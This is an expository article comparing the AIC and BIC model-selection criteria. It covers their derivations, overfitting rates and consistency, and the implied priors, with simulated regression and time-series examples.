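# AIC, BIC and the complexity of the true model: how a selection criterion shapes which hypotheses science accepts

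## How a penalty for parameters decides between models

Model selection in statistics means choosing among models of the same data. A model is a family of probability distributions with adjustable parameters, meant to describe how the data arose. A simple example is a straight line with random scatter around it, where the analyst estimates the line's height, its slope and the amount of scatter. Scientists select models when they decide which variables belong in a regression, how many past values a forecast should use, or which of two physical laws a set of measurements supports. They cannot choose by fit alone, because a model with more parameters can fit any data more closely, including the part of the data that is pure chance. They usually address this by using a score that rewards fit and penalizes each parameter.

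Two such scores are the most widely used. Hirotugu Akaike introduced the Akaike information criterion (AIC) in the early 1970s, and Gideon Schwarz published the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), also called the Schwarz criterion, in 1978. Zhang, Yang and Ding note in *Information criteria for model selection* that standard statistical packages include both and that different criteria typically give different results. An analyst therefore has to decide which criterion to use before selecting a model.

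### Likelihood, deviance and nesting

Suppose a response y may depend on one variable, x1, or on two, x1 and x2. Sutherland, Hare and colleagues (2023), in *Practical advice on variable selection and reporting using Akaike information criterion*, simulated a case of this kind, so that the right answer is known. They generated 150 observations in which y equals 30 plus x1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 3. Both variables took random values between −2 and 2, and x2 had no influence on y whatever. An analyst who did not know this would compare two candidates:

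- the small model, y = β0 + β1x1 + noise
- the large model, y = β0 + β1x1 + β2x2 + noise

The small model has three parameters (the two β's and the standard deviation of the noise) and the large one has four.

The likelihood of a model, at given values of its parameters, is the probability it assigns to the observed data (or the probability density, if the data are continuous). Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the parameter values that maximize it. Because likelihoods are tiny, statisticians work with their logarithms. The deviance is minus twice the maximized log-likelihood, so a lower deviance means a better fit.

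The small model is nested in the large one, meaning that it is the large model with β2 fixed at zero. The large model therefore fits at least as well, because the search for its best fit covers every value of β2, including zero. In practice it nearly always fits slightly better, because x2 and the noise will show some chance correlation in any finite sample. In the simulated data, x2 had no effect, yet adding it lowered the deviance by 0.16, from 736.10 to 735.94. Adding x1, which had a real effect, to a model with only an intercept lowered the deviance by 23.56.

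Nesting also makes the word "true" ambiguous. If β2 is zero, both candidates contain the process that generated the data, so both are correct. *Model Selection and Multiple Testing* (Dutta, Bogdan and Ghosh, 2015) reports that this has puzzled philosophers of science, who ask how anyone could reject the larger model while accepting a special case of it. Bayesians appeal to parsimony and choose the smaller model when both are correct. Statisticians have mostly adopted that convention, and "the true model" here means the smallest candidate that contains the generating process, if any candidate does. Overfitting is choosing a model with superfluous parameters, and underfitting is choosing one that lacks parameters found in the true model.

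### Bias and variance

Each mistake damages predictions in its own way. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, sets out the standard decomposition, in which the expected squared error of a prediction for a new observation is a sum of three terms:

expected error = noise variance + bias² + estimation variance

The noise variance is the scatter of y itself, which no model can remove. Bias is the systematic gap between the model's average prediction and the right one. Estimation variance arises because the analyst estimates the parameters from a limited sample, and another sample would give somewhat different values.

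Suppose first that x2 does matter, with a true β2 of 1, and that the analyst uses the small model anyway. The predictions will be too low by about 2 where x2 equals 2 and too high by about 2 where x2 equals −2. If x1 and x2 are correlated, the estimate of β1 will also include part of x2's effect, and collecting more data will not correct this bias or the prediction errors.

Now suppose that x2 does not matter and the analyst uses the large model. Its predictions are right on average, but the estimate of β2 is never exactly zero. In the data of Sutherland and colleagues it was −0.08, which needlessly shifts every prediction by −0.08 times x2. Zhang and colleagues show that in a linear regression, the estimation variance summed over the n data points equals the noise variance times the number of coefficients. Each coefficient therefore adds one noise variance to the total, whether or not it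 belongs in the true model. Here the noise variance is 9 and there are 150 points, so each coefficient adds an average of 0.06 per prediction.

A real effect can therefore be too small to be worth estimating. Shmueli gives the condition for linear regression. When only x2 is in doubt, leaving it out predicts better, on average over the observed points, whenever the true β2 is smaller in size than the standard error of its estimate. In the running example that standard error is about 0.21, so a model that leaves out a true effect of 0.1 predicts better even though it is false. With 1,500 observations the standard error shrinks to about 0.07, and including the same effect improves prediction. Noisy data, small samples, weak effects and strongly correlated predictors all favour the false but smaller model.

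Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018) show the same trade-off over a longer list of candidates in *Model Selection Techniques*. They generated time series in which each value depended on the previous three, and fitted models using from one to fifteen past values. The error on the data used for fitting fell with every added parameter, but the error on new data was lowest with three. When they changed the true number of past values to ten, the ten-parameter model predicted best with 2,000 or 3,000 observations, but not with 100 or 500. With the smaller samples, the error added by estimating all ten coefficients outweighed the benefit of including the right ones.

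### The two formulas as thresholds

Fresh data are usually not to hand when the choice has to be made, so a criterion has to correct the deviance for the large model's built-in advantage. With k for the number of parameters, n for the sample size and log for the natural logarithm, the two corrections, in the form that *What is in the model?* (2025) gives them, are:

AIC = deviance + 2k

BIC = deviance + k log n

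The lowest score wins. Akaike derived his penalty from an estimate of predictive error, Schwarz his from an approximation to a model's probability given the data. Applied to the four models that can be built from x1 and x2, the formulas give these scores:

| Variables in the model | k | Deviance | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 759.66 | 763.66 | 769.68 |
| x1 | 3 | 736.10 | 742.10 | 751.13 |
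| x2 | 3 | 758.86 | 764.86 | 773.89 |
| x1 and x2 | 4 | 735.94 | 743.94 | 755.98 |

(The AIC values in the paper by Sutherland and colleagues are slightly higher, by amounts that match a common small-sample correction.) Both criteria pick the model with x1 alone, but the runner-up is 1.84 points behind on AIC and 4.85 points behind on BIC.

When two models are nested, the penalties for their shared parameters cancel in the difference between their scores. If the larger model has q extra parameters, it has the better AIC when it lowers the deviance by more than 2q, and the better BIC when it lowers the deviance by more than q log n. Each criterion is then a significance test whose strictness the formula fixes in advance.

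The drop in deviance is very nearly the square of the t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. For x2 the t-statistic was −0.40, and its square is the 0.16 found above. AIC therefore admits a variable if its estimate is more than about 1.41 standard errors from zero, while BIC at n = 150 requires 2.24. AIC's threshold is linked to the rule for prediction, because when the true effect is exactly one standard error, the break-even point for prediction, the deviance falls on average by 2, the drop that AIC requires.

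An example from Dutta and colleagues is simple enough to work out by hand how often AIC accepts a needless parameter. It compares two models of n observations with a variance of 1, one in which the mean is zero and one in which the mean is free. Freeing the mean lowers the deviance by n times the squared sample average. If the true mean is zero, this reduction is the square of a standard normal variable, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The chance that it exceeds 2, the threshold at which AIC accepts the extra parameter, is 15.7% whatever the value of n. In regressions like the running example, the reduction follows the same distribution approximately, and more closely as the sample grows. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) gives the same figure, about 16%, for models of randomly fluctuating physical systems.

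BIC's threshold rises with the sample size, so its error rate falls from 3.2% at n = 100 to 0.9% at n = 1,000. BIC is stricter than AIC from n = 8, where log n first exceeds 2. From n = 47 it is also stricter than the conventional test at the 5% level, which requires a drop of 3.84. AIC is looser than that test at every sample size.

Sutherland and colleagues checked the AIC rate by repeating their simulation 1,000 times. The model with the unnecessary x2 ranked first in 12.8% of runs, somewhat below the theoretical figure. Part of the gap probably comes from the small-sample correction, which raises the threshold at n = 150 to about 2.11 and lowers the expected rate to 14.6%. The rest is small enough that it could be chance variation in 1,000 runs.

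### Two standards for a good choice

Whether an error rate of 15.7% is a defect depends on what the model is for. Ding and colleagues separate two aims, each with its own standard: inference, where the scientist wants to know which variables are at work, and prediction, where the scientist wants accurate forecasts and cares little which model wins.

A criterion is consistent if the probability that it selects the true model tends to one as the sample grows. Consistency is the standard for inference, and it presupposes that the true model is among the candidates.

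A criterion is efficient if the prediction error of the model it selects, divided by that of the best candidate, tends to one as the sample grows. No candidate has to be true, and the same one need not be selected each time. Prediction error here excludes the noise that no model can remove. Ding and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a series whose true model uses two past values. If the noise were included, a model using three would look just as good in the long run, because noise would make up almost all of both models' error. Once the noise is subtracted, the larger model's error stays 50% larger than the true model's, however large the sample.

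The two criteria roughly match the two standards. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) describes AIC as designed for predictive efficiency, not for recovering the smallest correct model. AIC must keep failing at that second task because its threshold never rises. BIC's threshold does rise, which makes it consistent under standard conditions. Dutta and colleagues conclude that each criterion will do poorly at the job it was not designed for. That advice is sound, but it leaves a scientist who wants both the right variables and good predictions with two answers and no estimate of how large the damage will be in a given case.

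How much harm a strict threshold does depends on the true model. It does little in the case with one real variable and one idle one, because x1 lowered the deviance by more than 23, enough to pass any threshold considered here. Sutherland and colleagues also simulated a harder case with 200 observations and six variables, of which four had real effects, of sizes 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, and two had none. In the dataset they report, AIC kept exactly the four real variables. BIC would have discarded the two weakest of these, which had p-values of 0.067 and 0.154, because its threshold at that sample size corresponds to a p-value of about 0.021. Keeping both was not wholly a gain for prediction. The weakest effect, at 0.1, was smaller than its standard error of about 0.12, and a forecaster would have done slightly better without it. The other effect was about twice its standard error, so dropping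 it would have made predictions worse.

One dataset proves little about either criterion, but it shows that the same rule can protect or mislead a scientist depending on how the data were generated, which the scientist does not know beforehand. Which candidate does each criterion tend to select when the true model is simple, and which when it is complex?

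## Where the two penalties come from

Akaike and Schwarz each derived a penalty without setting out to choose one. Each picked a quantity that a good model should score highly on, approximated it for large samples, and found that the approximation was the maximized log-likelihood minus a term that depends on k. Schwarz's penalty grows with the sample size and Akaike's does not because they picked different quantities.

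### Akaike's target: the fit to new data

Akaike presented his criterion in a paper of 1973 and again in 1974. He started from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a model's distribution lies from the one that generated the data. Write g for the generating distribution, and f(x|θ̂) for the model with its parameters set to their maximum-likelihood estimates θ̂. Then

KL divergence = E[log g(X)] − E[log f(X|θ̂)]

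where X is a new observation from g and E is the average over all such observations. Nobody knows the first term, but it is the same for every candidate. The candidate closest to g is therefore the one with the highest second term, the expected log-likelihood of new data. The statistician de Leeuw, in *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle* (2011), a commentary named after Akaike's 1973 paper, finds Akaike's reasons for preferring this measure of distance rather thin. He still considers it a natural choice, partly because the divergences of independent observations simply add up.

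The second term also depends on the unknown g. The maximized log-likelihood of the observed data can stand in for it, but is too high because the analyst fitted the parameters to the same data. Akaike's penalty is an estimate of the excess.

One can work out the excess by hand for n observations with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean μ. The maximum-likelihood estimate of μ is the sample average x̄. The deviance is, up to a constant, the sum of the observations' squared distances from the value used for the mean.

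- On the observed data, the sum of squares around x̄ is smaller than the sum around μ by n(x̄ − μ)².
- On a new sample of the same size, the expected sum of squares around x̄ is larger than the sum around μ by n(x̄ − μ)².

The same quantity, n(x̄ − μ)², appears both times. The further x̄ falls from μ by chance, the better the fit looks and the worse the predictions will be. Since x̄ has a variance of 1/n, this quantity averages exactly 1. The deviance on the observed data is therefore lower than the deviance on new data by an average of 2, which is the penalty AIC adds for one parameter.

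The general derivation has the same structure. Kitagawa, in *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models* (2025), splits the excess into three parts. Let θ0 be the model's parameter values with the highest expected log-likelihood.

1. On the observed data, θ̂ scores higher than θ0, by k/2 on average.
2. The values θ0 score equally well on observed and new data, on average, because they depend on neither sample.
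3. On new data, θ̂ scores lower than θ0, by k/2 on average.

In large samples the log-likelihood is nearly quadratic around its peak, so the gaps in steps 1 and 3 each behave like half a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom. Each gap therefore averages k/2, and the total excess averages k. Subtracting k from the maximized log-likelihood and multiplying by −2 gives deviance + 2k.

The error from step 2 averages zero, but Kitagawa notes that its variance grows in proportion to n, so the AIC of a single model is a noisy estimate of its target. Differences in AIC between models can be much less noisy. If two nested models are both correct, their best parameter values describe the same distribution, and the error from step 2 cancels.

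The argument requires a sample that is large relative to k, parameters fitted by maximum likelihood, a smooth likelihood with one well-defined peak, and a model that is not far from the truth. By de Leeuw's account, Akaike studied a nested series of models where the smaller model is "not too false", meaning that its divergence from the truth, multiplied by n, is about as large as the number of parameters. The omitted effects are then comparable to their standard errors. The choice between models would be obvious if these effects were much larger, and the smaller model would be true for practical purposes if they were much smaller. When a model is badly wrong, k may no longer be the right correction, though there are remedies for this.

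De Leeuw describes the 1973 paper as more about ideas than mathematics, and says Akaike left open the exact conditions for its expansions. Akaike and his students later published a rigorous version. Scientists have also applied the formula to models that are not nested, which the proof does not cover. Maier, in *Information criteria for deciding between normal regression models* (2013), calls that practice somewhat heuristic.

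### The small-sample version

In small samples the excess is larger than k. Kitagawa simulated it for a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, so k = 2. With 25 observations and 100 million repetitions, the excess averaged 2.272 log-likelihood units. It fell to 2.061 with 100 observations and 2.006 with 1,600. The excess is above k because the estimated variance tends to be too small, so new observations land further out in the fitted bell curve than they would in the true one.

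For regression with normal errors, Nariaki Sugiura worked out the exact correction in 1978. With k counting the coefficients and the variance, the resulting criterion is

AICc = deviance + 2kn / (n − k − 1)

With k = 2 and n = 25, the penalty is 100/22, or 4.55, compared with 4 under AIC. In log-likelihood units it is 2.273, almost exactly the simulated excess.

The correction can make AICc stricter than BIC, reversing their usual ranking. In the earlier comparison between a model with x1 alone and one with x1 and x2, the AICc penalty for the extra parameter would be 6.0 at n = 10, while the BIC penalty would be only 2.3. AICc remains the stricter criterion up to n = 21.

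AICc assumes normal errors, a correct model and an unknown error variance. Maier found that astrophysicists had overlooked the last assumption when they compared models of the universe's expansion. Their measurements came with error bars, so the variance was known and the AICc correction was unnecessary. In a linear regression with known variance, the excess is exactly k at any sample size, as it was for the single mean above, so plain AIC is the right formula.

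### Schwarz's target: the probability of the model

Schwarz, in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* (1978), took up the problem as a Bayesian would. A Bayesian analysis starts with two kinds of prior, that is, probabilities assigned before seeing the data. Each candidate model has a prior probability of being the true one, and within each model a prior distribution describes which parameter values are plausible. Schwarz assumed that every wrong choice costs the same, in which case the best decision is to select the model with the highest probability given the data. By Bayes' theorem,

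P(model | data) is proportional to P(model) × P(data | model)

The last factor, the marginal likelihood, is the likelihood averaged over the prior distribution of the parameters, whereas AIC uses the maximum value of the likelihood.

Averaging penalizes extra parameters without an added penalty term. A larger model can fit the data better somewhere in its parameter space, but its prior has to cover the whole space. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes the complex model's prior as thin, so its best fit must be much better than the simpler model's to make up for the many parameter values that fit badly.

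To see how large the penalty is, one can use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the log-likelihood near its peak by a quadratic.

1. With n observations, the curvature of the log-likelihood at the peak is about n times the curvature J that one observation contributes. The range of parameter values that fit the data well therefore shrinks like 1/√n along each of the k dimensions.
2. The prior does not change with n, so the share of it that falls in the well-fitting region shrinks like n to the power −k/2.
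3. The marginal likelihood is roughly the peak likelihood times that share. Taking logarithms gives

log P(data | model) = maximized log-likelihood − (k/2) log n + R

Here R is the sum of all terms that stay bounded as n grows. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (Mattei, 2019) gives the full expansion, in which R is the log of the prior density at θ̂, plus (k/2) log 2π, minus half the log of the determinant of J, plus an error that vanishes. Dropping R and multiplying by −2 gives BIC.

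Schwarz proved that R is bounded for independent observations from an exponential family, a class that includes the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions. His candidate models were linear subspaces of one larger parameter space. His only assumptions about the priors were that each model had nonzero probability and that the density of its parameters was bounded and nowhere close to zero. He concluded that the criterion is valid for large samples even outside a Bayesian analysis, because its leading terms do not depend on the prior. *Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes* (2015) adds the condition that the number of parameters must stay fixed as the sample grows. Schwarz's argument, like AIC's derivation, fails for models whose likelihood has no single well-defined peak.

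### The prior that BIC implies

R stays bounded but does not shrink as data accumulate, so BIC's approximation to the log marginal likelihood keeps an error of fixed size. Mattei reports that the error does vanish, at a rate of 1/√n, under the unit information prior, a bell-shaped prior that carries as much information about the parameters as a single observation. A scientist who uses BIC as a measure of probability in effect adopts that prior.

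The example with an unknown mean shows how much this matters, because its marginal likelihood has an exact formula. Suppose the small model fixes the mean at zero and the large one gives it a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation s. If both models are equally probable beforehand, the large one becomes the more probable when it lowers the deviance by more than

(1 + 1/(ns²)) × log(1 + ns²)

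One observation has a standard deviation of 1, so the unit information prior has s = 1. The table gives the required drop in deviance for that prior and for priors ten times narrower and ten times wider.

| Rule | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, s = 0.1 | 1.39 | 4.66 |
| Exact, s = 1 | 4.66 | 9.21 |
| Exact, s = 10 | 9.21 | 13.82 |
| BIC | 4.61 | 9.21 |
| AIC | 2 | 2 |

BIC is nearly exact for s = 1. It is much too strict for someone who expects effects of about 0.1, and at n = 100 that person should be more lenient than AIC. For s = 10, BIC differs from the exact answer by 4.6 at both sample sizes, so more data do not remove the gap.

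A constant error in the logarithm multiplies the odds by a constant factor. In the running example, BIC's 4.85-point preference for leaving out x2 corresponds to odds of about 11 to 1. The implied prior for the coefficient of x2 has a standard deviation of about 2.6. With a prior ten times wider, the same data give odds of about 110 to 1, and with one ten times narrower, 1.5 to 1. Analysts using these three priors would all choose the same model, but they would disagree greatly about how well established it is.

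An extremely wide prior favors the small model rather than being neutral. As s grows, the required drop in deviance grows without limit, so the small model is eventually selected whatever the data. This is called the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. Mattei illustrates it with a regression of daily ozone levels in New York on wind speed, maximum temperature and solar radiation. As he widened the prior on the coefficients, all three variables dropped out of the selected model one by one. BIC's implicit prior is at least not that extreme.

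The prior probabilities of the models are also part of R. A scientist who considers the small model 100 times as probable as the large one before seeing the data gets the same BIC scores as one who considers them equally probable. Yet that difference in opinion is equivalent to 9.2 points of deviance, twice BIC's penalty for one parameter at n = 100. As evidence accumulates, such differences stop affecting the choice. *Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes* objects that log n is not large in many practical analyses, which makes it doubtful to keep that term and drop the others.

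### Two different questions

Both derivations end with a penalized likelihood, but the two formulas serve different purposes, so they can disagree when both are right. Suppose there are 100 observations with a true mean of 0.15 and a variance of 1. The sample average has a standard error of 0.1, which is smaller than the error of 0.15 from fixing the mean at zero, so estimating the mean gives better predictions. The expected drop in deviance is 1 + 100 × 0.15², or 3.25, which is enough to favor estimating the mean under AIC but not under BIC. With a drop of that size and the unit information prior, the odds are about 2 to 1 that the mean is zero. Those odds are reasonable for someone who has only this weak evidence and does not know the true value, but someone who wants to predict the next observations should still use the estimate.

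The marginal likelihood also measures prediction, which explains the log n. Mattei points out that it can be written as a product: the probability of the first observation, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. It therefore measures how well the model would have predicted each observation from those before it, starting from the prior alone. By Akaike's argument, having to estimate k parameters from i observations lowers the log-likelihood of the next one by about k/(2i). These losses add up to about (k/2) log n over the whole sample, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n grows like log n.

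AIC's target leaves out this history. It concerns a model already fitted to all n observations, where estimation error adds k/(2n) to the expected loss on each new observation. Over n new observations this adds up to k/2, which is half of AIC's penalty. The other half corrects for the model fitting the old data better than it will fit new data. A parameter that made predictions worse early on, when there was little data to estimate it, may improve them now.

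A Bayesian can also reproduce AIC's threshold, but only with an unusual prior. In the example of the unknown mean, the exact rule requires a drop of 2 when s is about two standard errors. Since the standard error shrinks as the sample grows, s would have to shrink with it, as though researchers always used larger studies to look for smaller effects. Akaike assumed roughly this situation in his proof, where the omitted effects are comparable to their standard errors. Such a prior may suit a field in which researchers collect more data to detect weaker influences, but it makes little sense for a fixed physical constant.

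Schwarz saw the two criteria as competitors. He wrote that under his assumptions Akaike's criterion cannot be optimal in large samples, and that nobody seemed to have published a proof that it was. The first claim is right for his problem, in which the only loss comes from choosing the wrong model. It does not apply to prediction, where choosing a slightly wrong model may make the predictions almost no worse.

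Selection methods can disagree widely about the same data, as an example in Akaike's 1973 paper shows. De Leeuw recounts that Akaike reanalysed a time series for which the statistician Peter Whittle had used a sequence of likelihood-ratio tests to choose a model with four past values. AIC selected a model with 65. Akaike took this as a dramatic demonstration that such tests can mislead. But because the data were real, nobody knew the true number, so the example alone cannot show which analysis was better.

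### What the derivations assume about simplicity

Schwarz remarked that both procedures give "a mathematical formulation of the principle of parsimony in model building". In a limited sense, the mathematics justifies Occam's razor, the maxim of preferring the simpler of two adequate explanations, but neither derivation proves that simple models are more likely to be true.

Akaike's derivation does not assign probabilities to models. The 2k term corrects a bias in measuring fit, and the correction would be the same if every process had hundreds of causes. If AIC selected a small model even then, it would be because the sample was too small to estimate a larger one well.

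BIC concerns probabilities, and Mattei distinguishes two ways simplicity can affect them. The first is through averaging. When two models fit equally well, the simpler one has the higher marginal likelihood because its prior is spread over fewer possibilities. The second is through the assumption that simpler laws are more probable before any data arrive, which Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch, the founders of this branch of Bayesian statistics, called the simplicity postulate. BIC includes only the effect of averaging, so anyone who believes the postulate has to add it separately and defend it on other grounds.

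Schwarz's prior contains one substantial assumption in favour of simple models: it gives positive probability to the smaller model, in which the extra parameters are exactly zero. If an analyst spread the prior smoothly over all values of an effect, the value zero would have probability zero, and no amount of data could raise it. An analyst using BIC can conclude that an effect is probably absent only because the prior allows for that possibility. Whether that is reasonable depends on the subject. A physicist may have good grounds to think that a constant is exactly zero, while a sociologist may doubt that any two variables in a survey are entirely unrelated.

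## When the true model is simple and among the candidates

Suppose the extra parameters really are zero, the model without them is on a fixed list of candidates, and every effect in the true model is strong enough for any criterion to detect. The only possible mistake is then overfitting. Selection by AIC still sometimes overfits however large the sample, while selection by BIC does so less and less often as the sample grows.

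### Why more data do not cure AIC

More data do not make AIC more likely to drop a needless parameter. The parameter's estimate shrinks toward zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, but so does its standard error. The drop in deviance depends only on their ratio, so its distribution is the same with a thousand observations as with a million. Since AIC's threshold does not grow either, its error rate stays at 15.7%.

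*Model selection for stochastic dynamics* gives the general rule that if q needless parameters enter together, the drop follows a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom, and AIC accepts them when the drop exceeds 2q. The chance of this is 13.5% for two parameters, 7.5% for five and 2.9% for ten, because lucky and unlucky estimates average out over a larger group. But these odds are for a single comparison between two models. An analyst usually scores many candidates and keeps the best, so a needless parameter has more chances to be included.

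AIC can overfit only if the candidates include a correct model larger than the true one. Zhang and colleagues show that when only one of two nested candidates is correct, the probability that AIC selects it tends to one as the sample grows. In *On an Expression of Generalized Information Criterion*, Lu simulated regressions with 40 observations and five coefficients. When all five coefficients were large, AIC and BIC both chose the full model every time. When three were zero, AIC chose the true model in 55% of runs and BIC in 80%.

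### Parameters that enter in a fixed order

In some problems the candidates form a sequence. A forecaster deciding how many past values to use compares a model with one past value, a model with two, and so on, each containing the one before.

Start from the true model and add needless parameters one at a time. Each step lowers the deviance by an independent chi-squared amount, 1 on average, and raises the penalty by 2. The total gain in AIC is therefore a random walk that loses 1 point per step on average. AIC selects the model at the highest point of the walk, and it adds nothing if the walk never rises above its starting level. For a long sequence of candidates, a theorem about random walks by Frank Spitzer gives the probability of that:

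P(AIC adds nothing) = exp( −Σ P(χ²ᵢ > 2i) / i ), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

Here χ²ᵢ is a chi-squared variable with i degrees of freedom. The first terms of the sum are 0.157, 0.068, 0.037 and 0.023, and the total is 0.340. The probability is therefore about 0.71, so AIC overfits in about 29% of samples.

The same theory gives the expected number of superfluous parameters as 0.95, the sum of the probabilities P(χ²ᵢ > 2i) without the division by i. Since AIC adds no superfluous parameters in most samples, the average in the samples where it does overfit is higher, about 3.3. Shortening the list of candidate models reduces overfitting only a little. The chance of overfitting is 16% when the candidates include up to one needless parameter, 21% with two, 24% with three and 28% with ten.

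Both figures agree with the classical results. Shibata (1989), in *Statistical Aspects of Model Selection*, restates his 1976 theorem about models that predict a series from its own past values. As the sample grows, the chance that AIC selects too few past values vanishes, and the number it selects settles into a fixed distribution over the true number and the numbers above it, so some chance of selecting too many remains. Others extended the theorem to any fixed penalty per parameter, so replacing AIC's 2 with 3 or 10 would make overfitting rarer but not eliminate it. Woodroofe (1982), in *On Model Selection and the ARC Sine Laws*, treated nested models more generally and concluded that we should expect about one superfluous parameter even in a large sample.

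Sequences of this kind also occur in current research. *Memory in biological Lévy walks from the dynamic-entropy formalism* (Barra and Ladiana, 2026) asks how many of an animal's previous movements influence its next one. Selecting a needless parameter here would mean reporting a memory that the animal does not have. By the figures above, an analyst using AIC would make that mistake in 21% of large samples if two needless parameters were available, and in 24% if three were.

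### Parameters that enter in any combination

Overfitting is much more common when the candidates have no fixed order. Suppose there are ten needless predictors, independent of one another, and the analyst considers every subset of them. Each predictor then lowers the deviance by an amount that doesn't depend on which others are in the model, and AIC includes every one that lowers it by more than 2. The chance that it excludes all ten is 0.843¹⁰, or 18%. On average it includes 1.6 of them.

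When parameters must enter in a fixed order, the tenth can enter only with the nine before it, so its improvement in fit has to help offset their penalties. When the analyst is free to choose, a predictor that fits well by chance can enter alone. With ten needless parameters in a fixed order, AIC adds none of them in 72% of samples, four times as often as with a free choice.

The table gives the probability that each criterion adds nothing.

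| Criterion | Long list in fixed order | Ten predictors in any combination |
|---|---|---|
| AIC, any large n | 71% | 18% |
| BIC, n = 100 | 96% | 72% |
| BIC, n = 1,000 | 99% | 92% |

Predictors in real data are rarely independent, but moderate correlation changes the success rates little. Lu also simulated a regression with three real predictors and five idle ones, where neighbouring predictors had a correlation of 0.5. For five independent idle predictors, the calculation above gives AIC at most a 42% chance of finding the true model. In the simulation, AIC found it in 37% of runs at n = 40 and 41% at n = 200. BIC's success rate rose from 68% to 89% over the same range, close to the 90% that the calculation gives at n = 200.

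The size of the selected model grows with the number of candidates when any subset can be chosen, but hardly depends on the length of the list when the candidates form an ordered sequence. *Finite Sample Properties of ARMA Order Selection* (Broersen and de Waele, 2004) applies this to time-series models, where the number of past values and the number of past random shocks must both be chosen. It recommends comparing only models with one fewer past shock than past values, which turns a grid of candidates into a single sequence. The true model may no longer be on the list, but in finite samples the smaller risk of a bad selection largely makes up for that.

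### How fast the penalty must grow

A constant penalty does not eliminate overfitting, because unnecessary parameters still improve the fit by chance, and these improvements stay about the same size as the sample size n grows. To make overfitting disappear, the penalty per parameter has to grow without limit as n increases.

The penalty must also grow more slowly than n. Leaving out a real effect raises the deviance in proportion to the sample size, because every observation adds to the evidence. In the earlier simulated data, x1 lowered the deviance by 23.56 over 150 observations, or about 0.16 per observation. A penalty of 0.2n per parameter would exclude x1 from that sample and most likely from larger ones too. A penalty of log n per parameter soon becomes small compared with the evidence for any real effect.

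These two conditions are enough for consistency, under standard assumptions, when the list of candidates is fixed and includes the true model. BIC meets both, and AIC fails the first. Zhang and colleagues credit the linear regression results for AIC and BIC to Nishii (1984) and to later work by Shao. In 1988, Haughton proved that BIC is consistent for a broad class of models, which Dudley and Haughton describe as curved submodels of exponential families. *Score-Based Methods for Selecting Direct Causes in Reweighted Distributions* (2026) still relies on that theorem.

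Consistency in this sense concerns one large sample at a time. A researcher who adds data every year and recomputes the scores could still occasionally return to an overfitted model. Strong consistency means that, with probability one, there is a sample size beyond which the criterion always selects the true model.

The slowest-growing penalty that achieves strong consistency follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. In the earlier example of n observations with a variance of 1 and a true mean of zero, the drop in deviance from freeing the mean fluctuates as observations accumulate. It is usually around 1 but occasionally climbs much higher. By the theorem, it comes close to 2 log log n infinitely often, but exceeds any larger multiple of log log n only a finite number of times.

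Edward Hannan and Barry Quinn built a criterion on this boundary in 1979:

Hannan-Quinn criterion = deviance + 2ck log log n, with c greater than 1

The double logarithm grows slowly. With c just above 1, the threshold for one extra parameter is 3.1 at n = 100, 3.9 at n = 1,000 and 5.3 at n = 1,000,000, where BIC's threshold is 13.8. The criterion would exclude all ten needless predictors 43% of the time at n = 100 and 60% at n = 1,000, which puts it between AIC and BIC.

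AIC's threshold of 2 lies far below the boundary. *Almost the Best of Three Worlds* (2014) points out that, as a result, if a researcher keeps adding data and rechecking, AIC will with probability one select the larger-than-necessary model at infinitely many sample sizes. BIC and the Hannan-Quinn criterion will select it at only finitely many.

Later theorems on strong consistency require a slightly larger penalty, one that grows faster than log log n but slower than n. Rao and Wu (1989), as reported by Lu, set this condition for linear regression, and *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* sets it for factor analysis, a method that explains many measured variables by a few hidden ones. BIC meets the condition, but the Hannan-Quinn penalty does not because it is a fixed multiple of log log n, so its strong consistency depends on the sharper argument made for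 it.

### Why BIC also predicts better here

The true model already contains every real effect, so an unnecessary parameter adds estimation error without reducing bias. The usual defense of AIC, that it is meant for prediction and so doesn't need to find the true model, therefore fails here.

Superfluous parameters selected by AIC increase prediction error more than their number suggests. A superfluous parameter that is always in the model adds one unit to the prediction error, where a unit is the noise variance divided by n. AIC selects superfluous parameters only when their estimates happen to be far from zero, and these distort predictions most. For a long ordered list, Broersen and de Waele give the average added error as 2.56 units, or about 2.7 for each superfluous parameter.

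If the true model has two coefficients, its prediction error is 2 units, excluding the noise in new observations. The model that AIC selects has an average error of 4.56 units, 2.3 times as much, and more data does not reduce this ratio. BIC adds, on average, 0.28 units to the true model's error at n = 100 and 0.08 at n = 1,000. With the ten unordered predictors, AIC adds 5.7 units on average, more than half of the 10 that keeping all ten would add.

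BIC is efficient as well as consistent in this setting, because no other correct candidate predicts better than the true model. Zhang and colleagues state that AIC is neither consistent nor efficient when more than one candidate is correct. AIC's reputation for efficiency comes from problems in which no candidate is correct.

*Efficient and Consistent Data-Driven Model Selection for Time Series* (Bardet, Kare and Kengne, 2021) proves a result of this kind for a large family of time-series models, including models in which the amount of random variation depends on the past. It assumes a finite list of candidates that contains the true model. Under BIC, the expected error exceeds the lowest achievable by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/n. Under AIC, the excess is guaranteed only to be of order 1/n, the same rate at which the true model's error shrinks.

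### What consistency leaves open at a given sample size

Consistency describes a limit, which BIC can approach slowly. Its chance of admitting one needless parameter falls a little faster than 1/√n, so cutting that chance to a tenth takes nearly a hundred times as much data. To exclude all ten independent predictors with 99% probability, BIC needs about 50,000 observations. Strong consistency guarantees that the errors will eventually stop, but not by what sample size.

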